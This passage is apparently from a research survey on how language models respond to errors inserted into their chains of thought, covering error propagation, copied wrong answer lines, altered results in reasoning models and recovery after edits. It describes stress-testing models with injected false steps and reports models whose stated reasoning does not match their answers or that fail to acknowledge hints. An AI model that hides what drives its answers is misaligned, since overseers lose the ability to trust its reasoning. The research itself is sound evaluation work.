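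Cui and colleagues also proved that mistakes in the intermediate steps of worked examples do more harm than mistakes in their final answers. Random errors in the final answers average out as the number of examples grows, but part of the damage from errors in the intermediate steps remains. The proof compares steps with answers in examples supplied by the user, so it doesn't show whether an early or a late mistake in the model's own chain is worse.

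### What the human annotators changed

The rate of error propagation was the same under all four versions of the grader's instructions, but it could not have differed, because Jia and Mu had the grader reconsider only the continuations not already labeled as propagating the error. The two human annotators provide a better test of the labels. They agreed with the original labels on whether an error had propagated in 96.2% of cases, but on the full three-way label in only 76.0%.

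Most of the disagreement was about self-correction. Of 119 continuations labeled as self-corrections, the annotators judged that 86 had silently bypassed the error. With the instructions that produced the labels closest to the annotators' own, 89.2% of the non-propagating continuations were labeled as bypass. The published self-correction rates, such as 36.3% for Gemma on MMLU, are therefore probably much too high.

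The original labels overcounted error propagation on BIG-Bench Hard because the program that extracted the answers often picked up a stray letter "A" when Gemma had given the right answer. Of the 25 BIG-Bench Hard continuations in a random sample, the original labels counted 11 (44%) as error propagation, and the annotators counted 6 (24%). In a second sample of 35 BIG-Bench Hard continuations labeled as error propagation, the annotators confirmed only 21 (60%). If the same share holds throughout, the error propagation rate for BIG-Bench Hard falls from 40.9% to about 24.5%, slightly above MMLU's 22.3%. The annotators also checked 15 MMLU continuations labeled as error propagation and confirmed all of them.

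These samples are small, and the corrected rate could be from 18% to 30%. Still, much of the gap between MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard may be a scoring error. The extreme rates for some puzzles are doubtful for the same reason, including 87.1% for spotting logical fallacies, where the answer is a word. The differences among MMLU subjects are unaffected because they don't depend on BIG-Bench Hard. The result for multistep arithmetic is probably sound too, because its answers are whole numbers that a program can compare directly. However, the annotators didn't check any of the numerical edits to those sums.

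Labels can also distort research on a model's internal activity. Jia and Mu trained a classifier to predict Gemma's three kinds of response from its internal activity. The classifier was right 99.9% of the time with labels from the keyword rule and 75.0% with labels from Claude Haiku. Accuracy was higher with the keyword labels because they had largely followed the type of edit. Jia and Mu then tried to change Gemma's behavior by altering the activity that the classifier relied on. At the strongest setting, this changed 14 of 57 propagated errors to another outcome.

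Grading is no easier when the influence comes from a hint in the question. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which a reasoning model had switched to a wrong answer suggested by a hint, and applied three automatic graders to the same texts. The share of cases graded as acknowledging the hint was 69.7%, 74.4% or 82.6%, depending on the grader. One model ranked first of twelve under one grader and seventh under another. Rates at which models acknowledge an error or a hint are therefore hard to compare between studies that used different graders.

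### Larger models and models without chat training

All three models had 9 billion parameters or fewer, the range in which Aravindan and Kejriwal found the largest losses from wrong arithmetic. If error propagation depends on how hard a question is for the model, a much stronger model should also follow a false step once the questions are hard enough. Jia and Mu didn't have the computing power to test models with 70 billion parameters or more, and larger reasoning models may behave differently.

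The experimenters tried to test Lanham and colleagues' conjecture about base models by comparing Gemma 2 9B with its base version. The comparison failed because the base model rarely wrote a chain that they could edit. Without examples to imitate, it never produced the required three steps. With three worked examples, it answered 76% of GSM8K questions correctly but still wrote no usable chains for them, and it followed the format on only 22% of BIG-Bench Hard questions. Any difference in error propagation could have come from how the two versions laid out their reasoning.

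*Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) avoids this problem by interfering with the choice of tokens instead of editing a step. The experimenters blocked tokens that a model was likely to choose and measured what share of its originally correct GSM8K answers stayed correct. Under the mildest interference, the share was 8% for the base version of Qwen2.5 7B and 48% for the chat version. For Gemma 3 12B, it was 25% and 90%. The two versions of Llama 3.1 8B barely differed, at 14% and 16%. Chat training can evidently help a model get back to a correct solution, though not in every model family. But blocking a token makes the model continue differently without introducing a false statement, so there is no wrong number for it to detect.

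## A wrong answer line after correct reasoning

Jia and Mu had the model continue reasoning from the edited step to an answer. In a completed-chain test, the model can instead copy the answer line that ends many GSM8K solutions, such as "The answer is 28". In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia argues that many completed-chain tests therefore detect where the answer appears in the text rather than which steps the model's answer depends on.

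Suppose corrupting the end of a chain lowers accuracy more than corrupting the beginning or the middle. Most of the calculation may happen in the last steps, but a model that only copied the answer line would produce the same result, because that line is also at the end.

### Removing the answer line

Garcia's main comparison used Qwen 2.5-3B, a chat model from Alibaba with 3 billion parameters. Garcia split finished GSM8K chains into three parts and put wrong arithmetic or logic into one part at a time. In a second round, Garcia replaced the answer line with a sentence that stated no answer and left the reasoning as it was. The table gives the model's accuracy.

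| Part corrupted | With the answer line | Without the answer line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| Beginning | 98% | 94% |
| Middle | 97% | 90% |
| End | 21% | 92% |

Corrupting the end of the chain of thought lowered accuracy by 76 points with the answer line in place and by 4 points without it. The model got only 6% right from the question alone, so it did depend on the reasoning it was given.

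Garcia calls this a 19-fold reduction. The effect is very large by any plausible estimate, but the data don't support such a precise figure. The 4-point loss has a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 7 points, so the true ratio could be around 10 or well above 50. The two figures also come from different numbers of problems, 100 for the 76 points and 300 for the 4 points.

In the right-hand column, corrupting the middle did the most harm, but even that caused a drop of only 6 points. The drop may be small because the model can work around a wrong step. In the buttons problem, if the sum 42 + 14 = 56 is wrong, the model can still copy the 28 from the next step, and if that step is wrong, it can halve the 56 itself. The experiment therefore refutes the conclusion that the final steps matter most, but it doesn't show which steps do or where the calculation happens.

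Garcia also ran the comparison in the other direction, adding answer lines to the chains of 60 constructed problems that had none. A correct line raised accuracy from 17% to 57%, and a wrong one lowered it to zero. Without any answer line, the beginning of the chain mattered most. Corrupting it lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the end lowered it by 10 points. The early steps name the quantities that later steps use, so one would expect this of a model that follows the reasoning. But the problems differ from GSM8K in other ways too, so the comparison within GSM8K is better evidence.

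### Crossing the reasoning with the answer line

A further experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. For the buttons problem, the four chains would combine either correct steps or wrong ones with either "The answer is 28" or, say, "The answer is 31". Qwen 2.5-3B read 300 chains of each kind, with these accuracies:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 1.00 | 0.40 |
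| Wrong reasoning | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Garcia set out beforehand what different orderings of the chains by score would mean. If the model relied on the reasoning, the two chains with correct reasoning would score high and the other two low. If it relied on the answer line, the two chains with a correct answer line would score high and the other two low. If it relied on a mixture of both, Garcia expected the fully correct chain to score highest, followed by wrong reasoning with a correct line, then wrong reasoning with a wrong line, and finally correct reasoning with a wrong line. This last prediction is strange because it implies that correct reasoning lowers the score when the answer line is wrong.

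The results come closest to reliance on the answer line, since wrong reasoning with a correct line scored far higher than correct reasoning with a wrong line. But the reasoning also counted. When the line was wrong, correct reasoning raised accuracy from 0.02 to 0.40. Garcia puts the effect of the reasoning at no more than 5 points, a figure that covers only the chains with a correct line, where accuracy was already near its maximum. Averaging over both columns and both rows gives:

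- effect of the answer line = ((1.00 − 0.40) + (0.95 − 0.02)) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.77
- effect of the reasoning = ((1.00 − 0.95) + (0.40 − 0.02)) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.22

So the answer line had about three and a half times as much effect as the reasoning. Qwen3-8B, a larger model from Alibaba's next generation, showed much the same pattern, with values of 1.00 and 0.35 after correct reasoning and 0.99 and 0.05 after wrong reasoning.

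The effect also occurs when the answers are words rather than numbers. Qwen 2.5-3B gave the wrong answer from the final line on 76% of 150 commonsense questions.

### What makes a number look like the answer

Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, found the same behavior in even smaller chat models. Liu took problems the models had solved, kept the intermediate steps correct and replaced the final answer with a wrong number. Accuracy fell to 7.6% for Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and 8.4% for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The models did better without any final number, getting 39.9% and 18.3% right when Liu instead cut the chain just before the answer first appeared. About three quarters of the problems they solved from these shortened chains needed just one more operation, so the models had copied a wrong number when they could have calculated the right one.

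Liu then left the correct answer in the chain and added a wrong number after it, varying the wording. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong number as their answer.

| Wording of the added number | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is X" | 89% | 88% |
| "Should be X", within a sentence | 77% | 85% |
| The number alone | 45% | 26% |
| "Note: X" | 21% | 34% |

The number was in the same position each time, so position alone can't explain the copying. Garcia's tests with Qwen 2.5-7B show that wording alone can't either. The model gave the wrong answer as its own in 59% of cases when that answer came at the end of the chain, but in only 2% when the same answer was in a header above the question. Garcia attributes the effect to the line's content rather than its position, but the two studies together suggest that a wrong answer has to be both last and phrased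 as an answer for the model to copy it.

Liu also let the models write freely and found that their final answers matched the last number in their reasoning about 97% of the time, and more than 90% of the time when the answer was wrong. This is much weaker evidence of copying, because a model that miscalculated and then reported its result would produce the same match.

### Larger models mostly resist, with exceptions

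Garcia repeated the test with correct reasoning and a wrong answer line on models of up to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy was 0.00 for Qwen 2.5-7B, 0.39 for Microsoft's Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters and 0.94 for Qwen 2.5-32B. The 7B model was given a more strongly worded answer line than the other two, so its lower accuracy may not be due to size alone. The table separates the two wordings.

| Model | Wording of the wrong line | Right answer | Answer from the wrong line |
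|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Ordinary | 41% | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | Ordinary | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | Ordinary | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Ordinary | 94% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Strong | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | Strong | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | Strong | 27% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | Strong | 52% | 48% |

With the ordinary wording, the Qwen 2.5 models still improved with size, but the 7B model got 41% right, and nearly all the gain came between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Phi-4 is as large as Qwen 2.5-14B and did far worse. A wrong line can also do harm without being copied, because in 31% of cases Phi-4 gave neither the right answer nor the one in the line. But Phi-4 had more trouble with these problems generally, and got 85% right even when the line was correct.

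Qwen3-8B does not fit a simple size trend. In the experiment that crossed reasoning with answer lines, it gave the wrong line's answer after correct reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 56% for the smaller Qwen 2.5-3B. Model generation also seems to matter. With the strong wording, Qwen3-14B followed the wrong line 48% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the older Qwen 2.5-14B. Garcia writes that the tendency falls steadily with size, which is true within each of these two generations from 7 or 8 billion parameters upwards, but not across them.

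The base version of Qwen 2.5-7B, which has no chat training, followed the ordinary wrong line in 90% of cases, against 59% for the chat version. Lanham and colleagues had suspected that base models would follow inserted mistakes more readily, and at least this one does. The tendency evidently comes from pretraining on text, where a sentence stating an answer is rarely followed by a different answer.

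Liu found much less copying at this size. Qwen 2.5-7B repeated the added wrong number as its answer in 9.5% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 4.5% to 31.7%, depending on how Liu chose the number. But Liu left the correct answer in the chain and put the wrong one after it, whereas Garcia replaced the correct answer line. Two competing answers in the chain could lead a model to check which is right. Liu's result therefore doesn't contradict Garcia's, but it suggests that a 7-billion-parameter model does more than copy whatever comes last.

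### Altered results at the ends of long calculations

Reasoning models should be harder to mislead, since their training rewards checking. *Process or Result?* (Cui, Hooi and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 and ByteDance's Doubao. All five are from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. (Cui, Hooi and colleagues are a different group from the Cui and colleagues who studied a simplified transformer.)

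The experimenters had DeepSeek-R1 solve a problem, then changed between one and six digits in the final results of its calculations and left the working alone. Each model received the question and the altered reasoning, which was introduced as its own previous thought, and could reason again before answering. The problems were long additions, long multiplications and six GSM8K-style word problems with numbers in the millions. The experimenters counted only problems that the model could solve without the altered reasoning.

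One multiplication was 38,697,082 × 4,133,991, which equals 159,973,388,714,262. Changing one digit made the result 159,973,389,714,262. DeepSeek-R1 worked through the multiplication again and got every partial product right. In the last step, when adding 38,697,082 to 159,973,350,017,180, it wrote the altered total, which is exactly one million too high.

Cui and colleagues score each case as

score = altered digits ÷ (2 × altered digits − altered digits the model adopted).

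When one digit is altered, a model that adopts the change scores 1 ÷ (2 − 1) = 1, and a model that doesn't scores 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. Scores for single-digit changes therefore start at 0.5, so a score of 0.67 means that the model was misled in a third of cases, not two thirds. The table gives the scores for prompts without a warning.

| Model | Word problems | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
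| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Doubao | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 1.00 | – | – |
| o1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| o3-mini | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

On the word problems, DeepSeek-R1, Doubao and Kimi k1.5 always adopted the altered digit, and o3-mini never did. Cui and colleagues also report a security weakness in DeepSeek-R1. The model returned no final answer to three of the six word problems, so its score is based on the other three.

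The arithmetic scores seem to rest on equally little evidence. Every printed example uses the same addition problem or the same multiplication problem, and most of the scores match what six trials would give, one for each number of altered digits. If there were only six trials, o3-mini's 0.58 on addition means it was misled once, and Doubao's 0.92 means it was misled five times. The study shows that reasoning models can adopt an altered result, but it doesn't provide enough evidence to rank them.

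Warnings had mixed effects. Telling the models that the earlier reasoning might be wrong, or that it was wrong and they should ignore it, lowered DeepSeek-R1's score on the word problems from 1.00 to 0.83. Either warning left Doubao and Kimi k1.5 at 1.00 and raised o3-mini's score from 0.50 to 0.75. Starting the model's reply with a statement that its previous thinking had been incorrect worked better on the word problems, bringing DeepSeek-R1, o1 and o3-mini down to 0.50. On multiplication, however, DeepSeek-R1's score rose to 1.08, partly because it made new mistakes, which are scored as worse than adopting the altered digits.

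DeepSeek-R1's thinking times suggest that it didn't check the altered reasoning properly. It spent 74 to 150 seconds on three of the word problems when it solved them alone, but 14 to 18 seconds when given the altered reasoning. Cui and colleagues point out that properly checking a solution should take at least as long as solving the problem. O3-mini, which resisted the altered reasoning on these problems, took longer than it had alone. The models also noticed the change more often when more digits differed. Similarly, GPT-4 recovered more often from large errors than from small ones in Yee and colleagues' experiment.

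This test is harsher than a single wrong answer line because the altered result appeared wherever DeepSeek-R1 had restated the right one, often next to remarks that a second method had confirmed it. When Cui and colleagues deleted the passages in which the model reflected on its work, the average score on addition fell from 0.875 to 0.5, the lowest possible. They conclude that altered endings matter more than the structure of the reasoning. But the deletions may simply have removed several repetitions of the wrong number, and the averages probably come from only four trials each.

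### Garcia's three checks

Garcia proposes three checks for any study that corrupts finished chains:

1. Ask the question without a chain, to confirm that the chain reliably raises accuracy.
2. Record where the chains state the final answer, and treat a fixed position as a possible confound.
3. Corrupt the beginning, the middle and the end separately, and report all three results.

Where the chains do end with an answer line, Garcia also recommends repeating the third step without it.

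Qwen 2.5-14B is a good example because Garcia reports all the necessary figures for it. The model answered 27% of the problems correctly with no chain and 93% with an intact chain, so it passes the first check easily. For the second check, every chain ends with "The answer is" and a number, so corrupting the end also corrupts the answer line. For the third, accuracy was 93% with a corrupted beginning or middle and 76% with a corrupted end. When Garcia removed the answer line and repeated the test, accuracy was 90% with no corruption, and 90%, 87% and 88% with the beginning, middle and end corrupted, respectively. The loss from corrupting the end fell from 17 points to 2.

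Taken together, the results show that the model used the answer line when there was one and could answer without it. Corrupting only the end or only the middle could have misled an experimenter, since the 17-point loss from the first suggests that the final steps were essential, while the lack of any loss from the second might suggest that the reasoning had no effect on the answer. With 100 problems, the remaining differences of two or three points could be chance.

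The list doesn't include a harmless edit. Removing the answer line is itself an edit, and Garcia's own results show that it can do considerable damage even when no step is corrupted.

### Placeholder sentences and other weak points

Some chains had "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." in place of the answer line. With these chains, Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of its answer in 94 of 100 cases, and its accuracy fell to 6%. Corrupting the end of the chain then raised accuracy to 16%, which Garcia attributes to damage to the placeholder. But if the corruption fell on the placeholder, it may have left more of the reasoning intact than the same corruption did in the original chains. This could explain part of the contrast between 76 points and 4.

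A more neutral placeholder, "The calculation above gives the result", worked better but still lowered accuracy. Qwen 2.5-7B got 61% right with the answer line and 27% with this sentence in its place. Corrupting the end again raised accuracy, from 27% to 39%. Garcia therefore relies on the 76 problems out of 300 that the model solved in both formats. Among these, corrupting the end made 74 answers wrong when the answer line was present and 8 when the placeholder replaced it. The difference is too large to dismiss, but its exact size is hard to interpret because Garcia chose the problems by their results.

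The figures for Qwen 2.5-3B also vary more than the main comparison shows. Without an answer line, its accuracy was 96% in that comparison but 58% in another run, and between 61% and 75% in a test of three other placeholders. A small model's accuracy without an answer line seems to depend heavily on what replaces the line. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a strongly worded wrong line 100% of the time, but only if −520 counts as a match for 520. With strict matching the rate is 30%, though the model's accuracy is zero under both methods.

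All of these results come from one author, Garcia, who tested no model above 32 billion parameters. Liu's independent results make the basic effect believable in small models. The 94% from Qwen 2.5-32B suggests that a single wrong answer line would rarely change the answers of the much larger models that most people now use.

It is also unclear to what extent copying the line is a failure. A model given a finished solution and asked for the final answer may be reporting the solution's conclusion. Garcia acknowledges that the results can't distinguish this explanation from a tendency to complete a familiar format or a general preference for recent text.

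### Chains cut before the answer line

Garcia presents the main comparison as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' method, but they used a continuation test. In their problem about the Huhulians' TVs, the assistant itself wrote that the correct answer was "choice C, 4.67%" after reading the false 20%. When the experimenters asked for the most likely answer, the assistant probably copied that line. The altered chain had produced the line, so copying it passed on the effect of the mistake. An intact answer line in Garcia's chains is left over from the original solution, and an assistant that copies it hides the effect.

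Garcia also suggests that the older method would lead researchers to believe that the final steps matter most. Lanham and colleagues did not draw that conclusion from the mistakes they inserted, and their score could not support it because it averages over positions.

Garcia's own results support the distinction between writing a chain and reading one. When Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B partway through its own solutions and asked for an answer, it got 2% right after the first step, 14% after the second, 27% after the third and 56% after the whole chain. The model needed to write the steps to reach its answers. Yet when it read its own successful chains with a wrong answer line attached, it gave the wrong answer 69% of the time. So a model that ignores the steps when reading a finished chain may still have used them when writing it.

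The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model propagated only 5.1% of errors on GSM8K when Jia and Mu had it continue from an altered step, but it followed a wrong answer line 98% of the time in Garcia's test on the same set of problems. The edits were different, and the model may still have had access to its earlier thinking in Jia and Mu's experiment. The result depends so much on the procedure that a single rate of "following errors" would be meaningless for this model.

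The criticism also partly applies to continuation tests. If a mistake in Lanham and colleagues' experiment fell in the last sentence of a chain, and that sentence was "The correct answer is choice (D)", the edit produced a wrong answer line and left the model little or nothing to write. The chains were short, so this could have affected a fair share of the edits. Jia and Mu made no edits that late, but their confidence injection asserts a wrong answer in the middle of the chain. On the MMLU exam questions, it misled the model far more often than denying a fact did, and some of that gap may come from the announced answer. The criticism applies less to their comparison between exam subjects, which all received the same edits. It applies least to edits like the change from 56 to 54, which alter an intermediate number and leave the model to write every later step, including the answer line.

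## Models trained to reason: recovery from edits to their own steps

A reasoning model often rechecks a step before building on it, so a wrong step should do less harm in its chain than in a chat model's. Experiments have given conflicting results on how well this works. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the chains of nine reasoning models, and most of the models nearly always recovered. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, placed unhelpful text at the start of the chain, and in the worst case the model lost 92% of its original accuracy. Several models were in both experiments, so the difference must come mostly from the edits and the questions.

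### Seven edits at five points in the chain

The nine models have open weights and 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four are small Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The others include Alibaba's QwQ-32B, LG's EXAONE Deep 32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved: 600 from mathematics olympiads, 231 from science and 326 logic puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard. One mathematics problem asks for a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times its value when a 5 is written in front of it. The answer is 64, because 564 = 9 × 64 − 12. The table lists the seven edits, with examples from this problem where they are short enough to include.

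| Edit | Inserted text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's step | A correct next step | The new number is 500 + 10a + b |
| Paraphrase | The whole chain so far, reworded | – |
| Random characters | Enough to make one step unreadable | – |
| Encyclopedia text | An unrelated Wikipedia paragraph | A passage on slavery and the US Constitution |
| Wrong step | A plausible but mistaken next step | – |
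| False fact | An invented mathematical statement | Nine times a two-digit number is always 10 less than the number with a 5 in front |
| Unrelated opening | A sentence that starts on another topic | "Okay, so I need to consider" bias in machine learning |

Von Recum and colleagues applied each edit at the step nearest to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the chain. The model that had written the chain then continued it eight times with random sampling, which produced about 2.9 million continuations in all.

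The chat model Qwen 2.5 32B wrote the steps that were meant to be wrong, but some of them may be correct. In the paper's example, the "wrong" step is that the new number equals 500 plus the original and is 12 less than nine times the original. The problem states the same thing, so the reasoning model had nothing to correct. If many of the "wrong" steps were like this one, the recovery rates are too high.

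### Recovery on problems the models had already solved

The main measure is majority robustness, the share of problems for which at least five of the eight continuations reach the right answer. It is a forgiving measure. If each continuation has a probability p of being right, the chance of passing is

P(at least 5 of 8) = Σ C(8, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁸⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 5, 6, 7 and 8.

For p = 0.95 this is almost exactly 1, and for p = 0.8 it is still 0.94. An edit that raised each continuation's chance of failing from 5% to 20% on every problem would therefore lower majority robustness by only about six points. Von Recum and colleagues also give a stricter score that requires all eight continuations to be right, which would fall from 66% to 17% in the same example.

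Most models scored close to 100% on majority robustness after most edits, and the stricter scores were generally high too. Early edits did more harm than late ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered least often in every condition, and the larger models generally did best.

In another test on the logic puzzles, the experimenters inserted up to five wrong steps, starting 30% of the way through the chain, and let the model write a paragraph between insertions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

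| Model | After one wrong step | After five |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 94.2 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 14B | 98.4 | 93.4 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 98.9 | 94.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95.9 | 98.2 |
| EXAONE Deep 32B | 99.8 | 99.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8 | 99.1 |

The wrong steps barely lowered the scores of QwQ and EXAONE. Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored slightly higher after five wrong steps than after one, so differences of two points probably mean little.

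The smallest model's 63.4% is harder to interpret. The model had solved all of these puzzles before, but perhaps not reliably, and the experiment has no baseline from unedited chains like the one Iwase and colleagues measured. The fall from 63.4% to 45.6% is therefore better evidence of harm than the 63.4% itself.

### Whether "wait" helps a model recover

One of the DeepSeek models wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" after the false fact about multiplying by nine, then went back to the equation in the problem. After the Wikipedia passage, it wrote that the text was about slavery and the Civil War, then returned to the two-digit number. It also wrote "Wait" after the correct step from another model, then checked the step and accepted it.

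To measure how often the models expressed doubt after an edit, von Recum and colleagues had a language model label which of the next 20 sentences questioned the earlier reasoning. In unedited chains, 15.3% of sentences did. That share jumped immediately after most edits, most sharply after irrelevant or misleading ones, and returned to its usual level within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in chains that ended in the right answer than in those that didn't.

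The labels aren't precise enough to justify reporting results to three decimal places. In a validation set, the labeling model wrongly marked 12% of ordinary sentences as doubtful, not far below the 15.3% it marked as doubtful in unedited chains. Some of the largest groups of sentences it marked as doubtful were plain mathematics, such as a statement about the greatest common divisor of two equal numbers. The sudden rise in doubtful sentences after an edit is more trustworthy than the baseline, because a constant rate of false labels couldn't produce it.

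Doubt could help a model recover, or it could be a sign that the model has already detected the problem. The experimenters tested this on the logic puzzles by adding the word "Wait" right after the edit. The table shows how many percentage points the added word contributed to majority robustness, averaged over the models.

| Edit | At 10% of the chain | At 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated opening | 20.5 | 6.7 |
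| Encyclopedia text | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Paraphrase | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| False fact | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Wrong step | 0.9 | 0.6 |

"Wait" helped a great deal when the chain had changed the subject but hardly at all when it contained a mistake, because the models already recovered from most mistakes. The gain of 20.5 points after an early unrelated sentence means that recovery without "Wait" averaged at most 79.5%, well below the near-complete recovery in most of the other results.

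Models can also recover without expressing doubt. Phan and colleagues placed an arithmetic error such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of a model's thinking, then compared the result of that thinking with the final answer. On GSM8K, three DeepSeek-distilled models gave the right final answer after wrong thinking in 55% to 78% of cases, and corrected the thinking in fewer than 6%. In one case, a model's thinking ended at $20, but its final answer was $18, which was correct. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, corrected its thinking in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on a harder set of mathematics problems. How often a model writes out a correction seems to depend heavily on the model, so counting words like "wait" would miss many of the DeepSeek-distilled models' recoveries.

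### Rewording the chain

Paraphrasing, intended as a harmless edit, lowered recovery on the mathematics problems more consistently than any other edit. On the science and logic problems, random characters and encyclopedia text did more damage. Paraphrasing was also the only edit that reduced the share of sentences expressing doubt. That share was 0.068 in the reworded text and 0.076 in what the models wrote next, about half the usual level. The paraphrasing model had removed hesitations such as "Hmm, let me break this down", and the reasoning models then continued in the more confident style.

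Von Recum and colleagues conclude that the loss of doubt made the reasoning shorter and less accurate. This is plausible, but paraphrasing also replaced the whole chain up to that point, whereas the other edits changed one step. It sometimes changed the content too. When GPT-5.1 compared 100 paraphrases from each subject with the originals, it judged 98% of the science chains equivalent, but only 93% of the mathematics chains and 92% of the logic chains. Missing details in 7% of the mathematics chains could explain part of a small drop in accuracy. If missing doubt were the main cause, adding "Wait" should also have recovered more than three points, its largest gain, although one word may not be enough to restore a whole style.

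Lanham and colleagues found that rewording the opening of a chain barely affected their chat model's accuracy. Reasoning models appear more sensitive to wording, probably because phrases that add nothing to the calculation still influence whether the model checks it.

### What recovery costs

A model may need much more text to return to the right answer. The table shows the percentage change in chain length, excluding the inserted text.

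| Model | Correct step | Wrong step | Encyclopedia text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B | +14 | +32 | +665 | −37 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 0 | +9 | +124 | −60 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 14B | +1 | +10 | +54 | −62 |
| Llama Nemotron 8B | +9 | +18 | +158 | +238 |
| EXAONE Deep 32B | +6 | +9 | +53 | −22 |
| QwQ-32B | +8 | +16 | +167 | −44 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | +404 | +390 | +625 | +331 |

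An irrelevant paragraph lengthened the reasoning far more than a mistake did. QwQ wrote 16% more after a wrong step but 167% more after a passage from Wikipedia, which it could in principle have skipped. A correct step from another model serves as a control, because it causes the same interruption without an error. For every model except Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a wrong step increased the length by only 3 to 18 percentage points more than a correct one. Phi-4-reasoning-plus's chains became about five times as long even after a correct step, so the interruption itself seems to have caused most of the increase.

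Paraphrasing shortened the chains of seven of the nine models in the full results, but it lengthened those of the other two so much that the average change in length over all the models is positive at every position. Von Recum and colleagues nevertheless describe paraphrasing as shortening the chains.

A model can fail to recover from an edit without writing much more. Liao and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a worked solution as its first thought. When they changed the result in that solution, accuracy on contest problems fell from 71.4% to 37.0%, but the model wrote only 2% more than it did after the correct version.

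### Continuing another model's chain

Von Recum and colleagues also had one model continue another model's chain after an edit 30% of the way through. The table gives majority robustness in percent.

| Chain continued by | Started by DeepSeek 1.5B | Started by DeepSeek Llama 8B | Started by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 65.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 90.8 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
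| QwQ-32B | 97.1 | 98.4 | 99.3 |

Recovery depended almost entirely on the model that wrote the continuation. QwQ recovered nearly as often in the weakest model's chains as in its own, and a strong opening raised the weakest model's score by only about two points. But all the openings came from successful solutions, so QwQ didn't have to correct mistakes that the weakest model had made itself.

### Finding the first wrong step

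A model that recovers from an error may still be unable to say where the error was. Von Recum and colleagues tested this ability separately with BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of finished chains in which the model must identify the first wrong step. The chains cover matching brackets, logical deduction, multistep arithmetic, tracking swapped objects and sorting words. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the models.

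| Model | Brackets | Deduction | Arithmetic | Objects | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 35.0 |
| OpenAI o3 | 88.7 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.7 | 66.9 | 90.3 | 94.6 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 70B | 35.8 | 25.0 | 78.3 | 86.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 38.1 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, chat version | 15.2 | 57.2 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 2.8 |

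The best reasoning models did far better than GPT-4, even though only GPT-4 had worked examples in its prompt. But GPT-4 is much older, so the gap reflects general progress as well as training to reason. The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model still did worse than GPT-4 on deduction and sorting.

The two versions of Qwen3-30B make a fairer comparison. The reasoning version was much better at finding errors in brackets, deduction and sorting, but the two were practically equal on arithmetic and tracking objects. Training to reason therefore doesn't improve error-finding on every task. The chat version scored 76% on arithmetic, so GPT-4's 44% is not a limit for chat models in general.

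### Unhelpful text at the start

Yang and colleagues inserted their text at the start of the model's thinking and left the thinking open so the model could change course. They used four kinds of text and 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and programming. In one question, the model is given the values of a degree-5 polynomial from n = 2 to n = 7 and has to find its value at n = 8, which is 3/56.

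- Uninformative text consists of phrases such as "Let me break this down step by step", with no content.
- Irrelevant text is a model's reasoning about a different question, for example about photosynthesis.
- Misdirecting text solves a slightly altered question, here a polynomial of degree 3 and its value at 6.
- Incorrect text tackles the right question but reaches a wrong answer, here 1/9.

The main tests used five DeepSeek-distilled models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their average accuracy was above 70% without inserted text. Every kind of inserted text lowered it, and the irrelevant, incorrect and full-length misdirecting texts did the most damage. The larger models could nearly always identify irrelevant text when Yang and colleagues asked them to judge it, but this didn't stop them from following it in their own thinking. They were poor at judging incorrect solutions even when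 asked to.

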